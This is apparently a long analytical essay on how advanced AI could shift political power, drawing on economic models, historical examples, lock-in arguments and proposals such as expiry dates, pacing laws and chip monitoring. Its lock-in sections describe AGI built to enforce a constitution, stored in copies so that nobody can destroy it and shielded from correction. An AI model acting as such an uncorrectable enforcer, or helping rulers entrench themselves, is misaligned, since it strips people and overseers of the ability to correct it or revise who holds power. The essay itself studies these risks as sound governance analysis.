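As revolt becomes less valuable, the elite first stops offering the vote and then stops paying. But AI might not make revolt less valuable, because it would also make the economy richer and so increase what rebels could win. Suppose the 50 in the first row is a one-in-two chance of winning 100. If AI raised the prize to 1,000 and cut the chance of success to 5 percent, revolt would still be worth 50. It would fall to 5 only if the chance fell to half a percent. For revolt to lose value, surveillance and automated police would have to reduce the rebels' chances by a larger factor than AI increases the prize. An elite that is automating the economy has a strong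 reason to invest in repression too, and *AI Behavioral Science* (2025), a research agenda, cites a model in which automation and repression complement each other.

People who already have the vote are in a much better position. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that nobody can take it back, so in their model a democracy stays a democracy even if revolt becomes worthless. The majority keeps setting taxes and could do very well from a far richer economy. They argue that once people can vote and have formed parties, it is hard to exclude them again. But it is hard partly because the excluded can strike, protest and count on some soldiers to refuse to shoot. If machines took over the work of strikers and soldiers, the assumption would be much less safe. It therefore matters whether a country becomes democratic before it automates. A dictatorship that automated first might never have to share power,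 while a democracy would at least start with rules that gave people a claim to a share.

The threat of revolt could also rise before it falls. Acemoglu and Robinson, in *A Theory of Political Transitions*, argue that the poor are most dangerous to an elite when they have little to lose, as in a recession. If AI replaced office workers several years before it could replace police officers, millions of angry people might have free time while the government still relied on humans to control them. Because everyone would expect the people's leverage to fade, promises of future payments would be worth little, and the model predicts that people would hold out for something more lasting. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2024) reports strong evidence that democratic reforms have tended to follow temporary economic downturns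 and mass mobilisation. This is one of the better reasons for hope, but it applies only until machines can do the policing.

### Choosing what the majority wants

Even a right to vote that nobody can take away may give people little protection if those in power can cheaply change what voters want. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models an elite that needs majority support for its policies and can pay to shift public opinion. In the model, the elite knows which of two policies it wants now but not which it will want later, and persuading twice as many people costs more than twice as much.

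Suppose an elite values getting its way at 1, and moving a share of the public to its side costs 25 times the square of that share. If 70 percent of the public supports one policy and the elite decides it wants the other, it must move 20 percent of the public, which costs 25 × 0.2², or 1, the policy's full value. If only 52 percent support the first policy, the cost is 0.01. An elite that may change its mind therefore prefers an evenly split public. Kunievsky proves that a single elite either leaves opinion alone or moves it towards an even split, and that it moves opinion at least as far at each step when persuasion is cheaper.

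The result changes when two elites with opposite aims take turns in power. An even split is then risky for the elite in office, because its rival can easily win the majority back. The elite in office may prefer a majority too large for its rival to overturn, which Kunievsky calls a "semi-lock". In the two-period version, the rival will spend up to 1 to get its way, so the size of a safe majority depends on the cost of persuasion.

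| Cost of persuasion (multiplier) | Majority the rival will not try to overturn |
|---|---|
| 100 | 60 percent |
| 25 | 70 percent |
| 4 | 100 percent |
| Less than 4 | None |

When persuasion is expensive, rivalry between two elites can keep a society fairly united. As persuasion gets cheaper, the majority an elite needs to be safe from its rival grows, until no majority is safe. In Kunievsky's long-run simulations, very cheap persuasion brings back the pull towards an even split, because neither elite can stop the other from undoing its work.

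The model shows that competition between parties may not protect voters from manipulation, but it contains no data on whether AI can shift opinion this way. "Polarization" here means an even split on one question, not hatred between two camps. The model also assumes that the public never grows suspicious of what it hears. Real listeners sometimes resist propaganda, as in the German towns where Nazi radio seems to have reduced persecution of Jews. Propaganda from an AI that knew each listener might meet less resistance, or people might learn to distrust it.

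### Resistance and the parliamentary record

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that stories of gradual decline leave out the people who would fight back. Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that worsens the decline but none that slows it. Jedlička's examples of resistance include the Swing riots and the English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812. Many of the workers AI threatens today are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise, and American screenwriters have already gone on strike over its use. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden political upheaval caused by the expectation of very powerful AI, and points out that it could come before the AI does.

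The criticism is partly unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues consider whether governments, markets and culture could correct one another, and give reasons for doubting it. But they say little about unions, parties or protest movements. If hundreds of millions of people lost their jobs, they would very likely resist, though they might not succeed. The examples are less encouraging than they look. The Swing rioters did not get the vote in 1832, and the screenwriters could put pressure on studios because the studios still needed scripts from them. Jedlička also concedes that a failed uprising could strengthen those in power for decades.

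Resistance would matter most if it led to new laws while people still had leverage. Drago and Laine want governments to prepare, for instance with a public fund that owns shares in highly automated companies and pays part of the profits to citizens, or with a constitutional duty to meet everyone's basic needs. They would also forbid AI systems to own assets or sit on company boards. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests taxing AI services and paying rebates, and also giving people economic leverage comparable to a worker's power to withhold labour. Such leverage would go further towards answering Kulveit and colleagues than rebates alone, because it would give people who depend on the rebates a way to respond if the payments stopped.

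So far, politicians have shown little interest in securing such a share. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, used language models to sort 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. Even in 2026, fewer than one speech in a hundred was about AI and work. Of the responses speakers proposed, 55.2 percent involved promoting and investing in AI, 21.8 percent regulating or restricting it, and 20.6 percent training. Only 2.3 percent involved compensation, such as unemployment insurance or a basic income.

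Radical right parties often do well among workers at risk from automation, but they mostly sided with the mainstream right in favour of rapid adoption. The radical left supported restrictions most clearly. Governing parties were also more likely than opposition parties to describe AI as an opportunity, which fits the general pattern that incumbents welcome technology they expect to control.

Politicians' speeches may not match the laws they pass, and few politicians will campaign for compensation before many voters have lost anything. Regulation could also protect people's leverage better than compensation would, for example by giving workers a say over how employers use AI. Still, parliaments are mostly discussing how to adopt AI faster. Most have barely begun to help people secure their share, which may have to happen before people's bargaining power falls.

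### If AI spreads slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that the transition will be fast enough to catch institutions unprepared. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. The last step usually takes decades. Factory owners needed about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity, because they had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and think that more and more human work will consist of directing and checking AI.

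AI does much better on tests than on real research inside OpenAI and Google, which fits this view. But Anthropic's recent speed-up suggests that at least some organisations can reorganise their work around AI within a year or two. Unlike electric motors, AI may also be able to help with the reorganisation itself. Forty years therefore seems too long as a central estimate, but it is quite plausible that hospitals, courts and armies will change much more slowly than software companies.

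The disagreement about where the transition ends is more important than the one about its speed. A slow transition would give voters several elections in which to respond, but Drago and Laine acknowledge that people may fail to react to a change if it is slow enough, and Kulveit and colleagues never assumed a fast transition. If AI always needs human supervision, some people will keep leverage, though perhaps not many. Ten thousand engineers who supervised a country's automated army and tax office could bargain very effectively with its government, but the tens of millions of other citizens would gain only if the engineers took their side.

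### Why countries could diverge

The same technology could leave citizens powerful in one country and powerless in another. Nagar and Eaves (2026), in *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?*, treat AI as a critical juncture that will magnify existing differences between institutions, much as the Black Death did in eastern and western Europe. They give four reasons:

- AI affects many industries, and each country will favour the ones it depends on.
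- AI changes faster than law, so old laws decide what happens first. American social media platforms, for example, at first removed deepfakes that someone reported as copyright violations but not those reported as violations of privacy.
- Access is very unequal. The United States and China have most of the world's AI computing power, while 2.2 billion people are not online.
- Governments disagree about what AI is. The United Arab Emirates appointed a minister to promote it, while Britain set up an institute to test its dangers.

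They expect the widest divergence if AI advances quickly and stays concentrated in a few countries. If it advances slowly and spreads widely, governments can learn from one another.

Most of their evidence shows governments creating different laws and agencies, not power moving between groups. Two countries could regulate AI differently and leave the same people in charge. Their rule is more useful when combined with the evidence on oil. A country with strong democratic institutions and profitable AI companies could develop as Norway did, while a dictatorship with the same companies could end up like Equatorial Guinea, but richer. A third country might have neither AI companies to tax nor workers who could compete with imported AI services. Its government would need its citizens no more than the other two governments need theirs, and would have less to give them.

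### Drift or decision

Companies and governments would control most of the machines, so the control test favours incumbents unless AI systems end up making the decisions themselves. On the dependence test, rulers might need almost nobody. In most of the earlier cases, the people in power had reason to block change, as when the Russian and Austrian emperors held back railways to protect themselves from their subjects. Here ordinary voters have the most to lose, and in a democracy they have the formal power to stop or shape the change. They also have realistic alternatives, such as public ownership, taxes or a ban on automated policing. But each loss of leverage makes it harder for voters to resist the next.

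A change that takes 40 years and consists of millions of separate decisions to automate a task is probably not a critical juncture by Capoccia and Kelemen's definition. No single decision to replace a clerk or buy a drone would make much difference. The change is closer to what Thelen and others call drift. A constitution could guarantee free elections throughout while elections gradually decided less.

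Some decisions within the process would still be large and fairly sudden. A legislature might decide whether machines may use force against citizens without a person approving it, or who owns the profits of the largest AI companies. A few years in which such questions were open could count as a critical juncture if the answers lasted for a century, even though automation went on before and after. The 2026 dispute over military use of Claude was an early example, and two of the parties to it were a company and a cabinet secretary rather than voters.

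The result would also differ between regimes. In a dictatorship, the public's loss of leverage would reinforce the existing rulers' power. In a democracy, officials and company owners would take over power that voters now hold, which would be a reset even if every politician and executive kept the same job.

A gradual change has no obvious date, so people would have to watch for it in statistics. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of economic output and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. Drago and Laine would look at where governments get their money. Taxes on companies supplied 11.5 percent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. If the share of a democracy's revenue that came from AI companies were climbing towards the Saudi figure, the country would still have elections, but its government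 would lose much less by ignoring them.

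## What could make a new distribution of power permanent, and what keeps it open to revision

Dynasties, parties and treaties have kept some people in power for centuries, but nobody has yet kept it permanently. Rulers die, their successors want different things, and wars or inventions eventually disrupt the existing order. Some researchers think advanced AI could remove these causes of change one by one. Whoever held power at that point might keep it for as long as civilisation lasts, so any rules that let later generations change who holds power would have to be in place beforehand.

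### Why earlier settlements decayed

William MacAskill describes the danger that a new distribution of power could become permanent in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Some of the mechanisms in the essay would give rulers more control over the future, and others would make surprises rarer. The table compares these mechanisms with ways that change happened in the past.

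| Cause of change | Historical example | How AI might remove it |
|---|---|---|
| **Rulers die** | Austria's first steam railway came only after Francis I died | Medicine could stop ageing, or an AI that imitates a ruler could go on governing |
| **Successors differ** | Alexander II freed the serfs, which his father had not done | Rulers could choose the values of the AI systems, and perhaps the children, that come after them |
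| **Subordinates disobey** | German army units revolted in 1918 | Designers could make AI soldiers and police permanently loyal |
| **Rivals win** | Defeat in the Crimea pushed Russia to industrialise | One state could dominate the rest, or defence could become so easy that nobody could conquer anyone |
| **Surprises happen** | The Black Death, the printing press | AI could predict and prevent disasters, and eventually there might be little left to invent |

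Automated police would extend technology that already exists, while an end to ageing may be far off. But a ruler might not need to live forever for their rule to last. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s training an AI to closely imitate his personality, then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it.

Control over people's values would change dictatorship even more. A government that knew its citizens would never want to rebel would have no reason to watch them. Even in a free society, if people designed every new mind to share the moral views of the day, those views might never improve. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them, and MacAskill thinks the same may be true of morals.

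### An AI that enforces a constitution

The most detailed mechanism comes from *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can. As MacAskill summarises the argument, a dominant government that wanted its constitution to last could:

1. train an AGI to understand the constitution and to want to enforce it
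2. give it power over the army and police, including the power to stop anyone from building disloyal AI
3. store copies of it in many places, so that no accident or attack could destroy them all
4. reload the original from time to time to check that its successors still had the same goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and ask what they meant. Two countries could similarly bind themselves to a treaty if each could verify that the other's military AI would comply with it.

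Binding promises could prevent wars, but they could also remove one of the main reasons elites have shared power. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, an elite sometimes has to give poor people the vote because nobody believes it will keep paying them. In the earlier example, a successful revolt was worth 50 and people valued next year's income at 0.9 of this year's. An AI-enforced promise of 5 a year forever would also be worth 50. The elite could therefore prevent a revolt and keep its monopoly on power by paying half of what voters would have awarded themselves.

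Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say a feature of society becomes locked in when there was real doubt about how it would turn out in the long run, and that doubt then shrinks substantially. Under this definition, the same people or laws need not stay in place. If the United States or China came to dominate the world, its government might change a great deal over the following centuries, but its victory could still rule out most of the futures that the other country would have produced.

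### How a short reign could become a long one

Even an arrangement with a 95 percent chance of surviving each decade will probably not last two centuries. MacAskill replies that the chance could rise over time. A world government that was secure for ten years could use that time to secure itself for the next 20, then use those 20 to prepare for another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

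Suppose such a government has a 10 percent chance of losing power in its first ten years, and each later period is twice as long as the one before. If the risk stays at 10 percent per period, the government has a 43 percent chance of surviving eight periods, or 2,550 years, and that chance keeps falling towards zero. If the risk instead halves each period, the chance of surviving forever is about 81 percent.

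For a government to have a chance of lasting forever, though, its risk of losing power has to fall quickly. If the risk were 10 percent in the first period, 5 percent in the second, 3.3 percent in the third, and kept falling in that pattern, the government would still lose power eventually, although it might take a very long time. The argument therefore depends on rulers getting better at staying in power faster than new dangers appear.

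MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. A fall of a third would leave most of the uncertainty in place, since the standard deviation, a more intuitive measure of spread, would fall by only about 18 percent. MacAskill attributes most of the reduction to causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. The figure is a personal judgement rather than the output of a model, and it partly depends on how soon very powerful AI arrives. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill puts the chance that an intelligence explosion begins within ten years at more than one in three.

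### Would the effects wash out?

Sceptics argue that the effects of almost anything people do now will eventually fade. The historical record supports them, because the same few centuries that brought the vote to Britain also ended the Russian and Austrian monarchies. MacAskill replies that past change does not prove that change will continue, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always settles in one slot. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that history must always keep changing, but it does not show that change is about to stop.

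Holden Karnofsky argued that transformative AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years. He later named this as one of the weakest parts of the case in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, and called the original discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman have since supplied much of the missing detail, but several doubts remain.

For AI to make a distribution of power permanent, its first generation would have to control every later one. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes the obvious method while considering how the United States could reassure other countries that it would not use AI to trample on them. Each system would refuse to help build a successor unless the successor would follow the same rule. But developers cannot yet steer one generation of AI reliably, let alone a long chain of them. The method would also suppress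 a safety feature, the ability to correct an AI whose goals turn out to be wrong, so a ruler who used it would depend entirely on having got the first system right. Reloading the original would correct an AI that had drifted, but not a mistake that was there from the start.

A constitution also has to cover situations its drafters never imagined. The original AGI could give a consistent answer about a new kind of mind or property, but if the answer was bad, consistency might make the regime brittle.

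Competition between rivals might also keep a distribution of power from becoming permanent. A reader of MacAskill's summary asked what would happen if several immortal rulers or AI institutions with conflicting values competed, since something like natural selection might keep changing the result. MacAskill's argument for permanence depends on either one dominant power or a world where attacks almost never succeed, and neither is certain.

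These doubts seriously weaken confident predictions about millions of years, but they matter much less for predictions about two or three centuries. A regime with loyal automated police and no serious foreign rival could last that long even if nobody ever made a perfect copy of a ruler. Its eventual end would make little difference to everyone alive at the time.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a problem that affects almost every attempt to keep a new distribution of power from becoming permanent. When a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

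Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes the early half of the dilemma in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026). AI's radical effects had not yet appeared, so it was hard to persuade politicians to act and hard to know what they should do. Anthropic and other safety advocates therefore asked for measures that would "preserve optionality", such as transparency laws and data on jobs.

Collingridge similarly argued that because people will make mistakes with a new technology, they should prefer choices that are easy to reverse. The measures below are meant to keep choices reversible, but each preserves something different.

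### Expiry dates

Expiry dates can keep laws and institutions open to revision. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions should end after a fixed time, perhaps 20 years, unless people renew them. If AI had greatly sped up the pace of change, the limit could instead be a certain amount of computation. MacAskill thinks expiry dates would suit questions that nobody is yet wise enough to settle, such as what rights AI systems should have. Thomas Jefferson made the same argument to Madison, proposing that every constitution expire after 19 years.

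Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton found in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009) that only about half of national constitutions since 1789 could be expected to last more than 19 years. At that rate, about 3 percent would last a century. But a new constitution does not always bring new rulers. After the Civil War, the old Southern elite used its wealth and connections to recover much of its power under rules that Congress had designed to weaken it. The short lives of constitutions therefore make power look more open to revision than it is.

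Temporary arrangements can also make agreement easier. The countries that built Intelsat, the first global system of communications satellites, began in the 1960s with interim agreements. They started renegotiating after five years, and permanent terms took effect four years after that. MacAskill argues that the time limit helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

The usual objection to expiry dates is that governments renew whatever is about to expire. In 2001 the US Congress set 16 of the surveillance powers in the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent, and it renewed the other two several times before letting them lapse in 2020. Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty likewise gave up their chance to refuse renewal when they extended it indefinitely in 1995.

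An expiry date can be useful even when a law is usually renewed. From 1689 the English Parliament authorised army discipline for only about a year at a time. It nearly always renewed the law, but a king who wanted an army had to keep summoning Parliament and listening to its complaints. The deadline worked because Parliament was independent of the king and could credibly refuse. A legislature that depended on an AI-equipped executive for its safety might renew whatever powers the executive asked for.

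### Slower development at the decisive stage

Slowing AI development gives people more time to act. MacAskill suggests several ways to slow it, including mandatory safety tests for any AI that helps to develop other AI, and a ban on companies pooling their computers once an intelligence explosion has begun. Pooling would quickly give the largest training runs about three times as much compute.

In November 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined a more specific proposal, a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, put outside evaluators inside AI companies and limit how fast AI can improve itself. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or release.

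The 90-day wait would matter most if progress became very fast. If a company needs a year to develop each model, another 90 days makes little difference. If AI could do the job in a week, the wait would limit the company to about four generations a year, or five if the wait were 60 days. But it wouldn't limit how much each generation improves on the last, so a single large improvement could still give one company a dangerous lead.

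Amodei calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In June, Anthropic had said it would favour a pause only if several well-resourced developers in several countries stopped on the same terms, according to Fortune (2026). In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman instead called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to VandeHei and Allen, they argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it was far beyond their understanding.

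All of these proposals require rivals to trust each other. MacAskill is fairly hopeful, because leaders who are already powerful have little reason to gamble on an economy that doubles every six months, and because each country would soon notice if the other cheated. A repeated game shows why noticing quickly matters, and when cooperation could still fail. Suppose slowing down together is worth 3 a year to each of two countries and racing is worth 1 a year. A country that cheats gets 5 for one year, after which both race. If each country values a gain next year at 0.9 of the same gain this year, cooperating forever is worth 30 and cheating only 14, so neither cheats. But if a one-year head start gave the cheating country lasting dominance, worth 5 every year, cheating would be worth 50. Countries would therefore find it much easier to agree on a slowdown before any of them thinks a short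 lead could be decisive.

Politicians have moved slowly. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the September accord at the White House covers internal controls, audits and board oversight but is voluntary. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has called for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has endorsed the idea. According to VandeHei and Allen, there were still no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first call for a slowdown.

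### Divided control, on Earth and in space

Dividing control of AI preserves people's ability to refuse orders. MacAskill suggests that armed forces should buy AI from several suppliers, that more than one branch of government should oversee it, and that even a company's top executives should have limited access to its strongest systems. Engineers could also train AI to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup. These measures would partly replace the check provided by soldiers and officials, who have sometimes refused orders.

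Countries can divide control too. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan make chips or equipment that the leading AI companies cannot quickly replace, so they would have considerable bargaining power early in an intelligence explosion. They would lose that power once the leader had enough chips or could build its own factories.

Expansion into space could upset any balance of power on Earth. The sun gives off more than a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, and a country or company with a temporary technical lead could capture some of it and outgrow everyone else without attacking anyone. Other star systems might also be much easier to defend than to attack, in which case the first settlers could keep them indefinitely.

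MacAskill therefore wants early limits on claims to resources in space. They could take effect only if an intelligence explosion begins, or once the space economy reaches 1 percent of the size of Earth's. Nobody would have to give up anything they own if the limits were adopted today, but few diplomats will spend time on a problem they think is centuries away. It is unclear which private uses of space the Outer Space Treaty allows, and the United States is permissive about extracting resources there. A clause that makes claims outside the solar system depend on international agreement might meet little resistance now but much more if it is proposed later.

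### Keeping the ability to restrain AI

A government that decides in 2030 to restrain AI may no longer be able to. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines what would take this option away. The paper assumes that governments would ban training runs above a compute threshold, move AI chips into data centres they could monitor, restrict some research and check that other countries were doing the same. People could still use existing models.

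Barnett identifies 15 ways such a system could become much harder or impossible to set up, and rates how easily each could be reversed.

| Reversibility | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| **Almost impossible** | More efficient training methods, new kinds of AI, the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, its release, and the release of AI that can operate without people |
| **Difficult** | Chips that nobody can track, more widespread chip production, training spread over many small sites, failed limits on research, dependence on AI, and geopolitical changes such as a more divided world |
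| **Reversible** | Tampering with chip monitors, lobbying by AI companies, refusal to accept inspectors, and weak enforcement |

Three of the four reversible problems are political, while all five of the nearly irreversible ones are technical. This suggests that governments could still find the will to act quite late, but might no longer have the means to do so.

If training kept getting more efficient, a system that monitored only large data centres would eventually miss dangerous models. The compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three to 60 each year, depending on the estimate. If a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, an equally capable one would take 100 in a little over six years at the slowest rate, or in about 20 months at the fastest. Dangerous models that already exist are even harder to control, because they can run on a few chips and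 nobody knows how to prove to a foreign government that every copy is gone.

Barnett concedes that none of these pathways has a clear point of no return, and recommends acting early for that reason. Governments could start by requiring chips that report their location, recording who owns them, and funding research on how to tell training from ordinary use. The advice is sensible for cheap measures like these but less helpful for expensive ones, because if nobody knows where the point of no return is, there is always a case for doing more.

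### Who writes the rules

Measures to restrain AI can also concentrate power. Barnett wants governments to limit direct chip sales to small buyers and encourage those buyers to rent computing power from large cloud companies, which would be easier to inspect. This would strengthen the few companies that already own most of the world's AI compute. Barnett also wants to keep chip production in few places, while MacAskill would like American allies to build additional advanced chip factories so that no single country ends up with all the power. A compromise is possible because Barnett would accept new factories in countries likely to allow inspections, but each additional producer makes inspection harder.

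Stopping a secret attempt to seize power would require officials who knew what every leading company was doing and could shut it down. Those officials, or a president who commanded them, would be well placed to seize power themselves. The American government's improvised licensing in 2026 already gave it some of this leverage. An international project would have the same problem on a larger scale. MacAskill warns that whoever controlled superintelligence might gradually become something like a world government, so a project's internal voting rules could determine who governed everyone.

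Companies can also use rules against their competitors. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. VandeHei and Allen quote him as arguing that large AI companies can absorb the fixed costs and small ones cannot. If compliance cost $50 million a year, a company with $30 billion in revenue would spend less than 0.2 percent of it, but a start-up might have to close. The objection is strong if the law covers small companies, but limiting the law to models that cost billions to train would weaken it. Exempting small models has a drawback too, since advocates of AI safety worry about models that anyone can download and modify.

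In October, critics accused Anthropic of seeking weak rules after a draft bill it had been circulating to lawmakers leaked to the press. Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill was much weaker than the Frontier Act already before Congress, arguably made it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model, and might have prevented stricter rules later. Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). A leading company can therefore gain from rules that are too strict for its rivals or too lenient for itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that a commercial race is dangerous but points out that Anthropic was winning it when Amodei proposed to slow it down, and asks why the industry should police itself at all.

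It is less clear that delay would help the leader. If every company slows down equally, a rival six months behind stays six months behind, but the leader's advantage in research effort shrinks. For example, a six-month lead is a fivefold advantage when research effort grows 25-fold a year, but only a 2.2-fold advantage when it grows fivefold a year. Delay would help the leader if the rules also kept new companies out, or if they fixed the present ranking in law as the nuclear treaty did. Delay would also give governments more time to prepare, which is welcome in a democracy with working courts, but worrying where a dictatorship could use the time to keep automating its police.

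Expiry dates can reduce the conflict if they apply to the right rules. Powers and restrictions with expiry dates both lapse when nobody acts. A government's authority to block training or inspect companies should therefore expire unless an independent legislature renews it. A ban on using AI to overthrow elected institutions should not expire, because a would-be dictator would only have to wait for the deadline. Yet even a good ban could go wrong if AI enforced it so perfectly that nobody could ever amend it. *Demonstrating Restraint* points out that technology able to make a principle such as state sovereignty permanent could do the same for a malicious one. It would be safer to keep such bans under human control and make them hard to repeal, for example by requiring large majorities in two successive parliaments.
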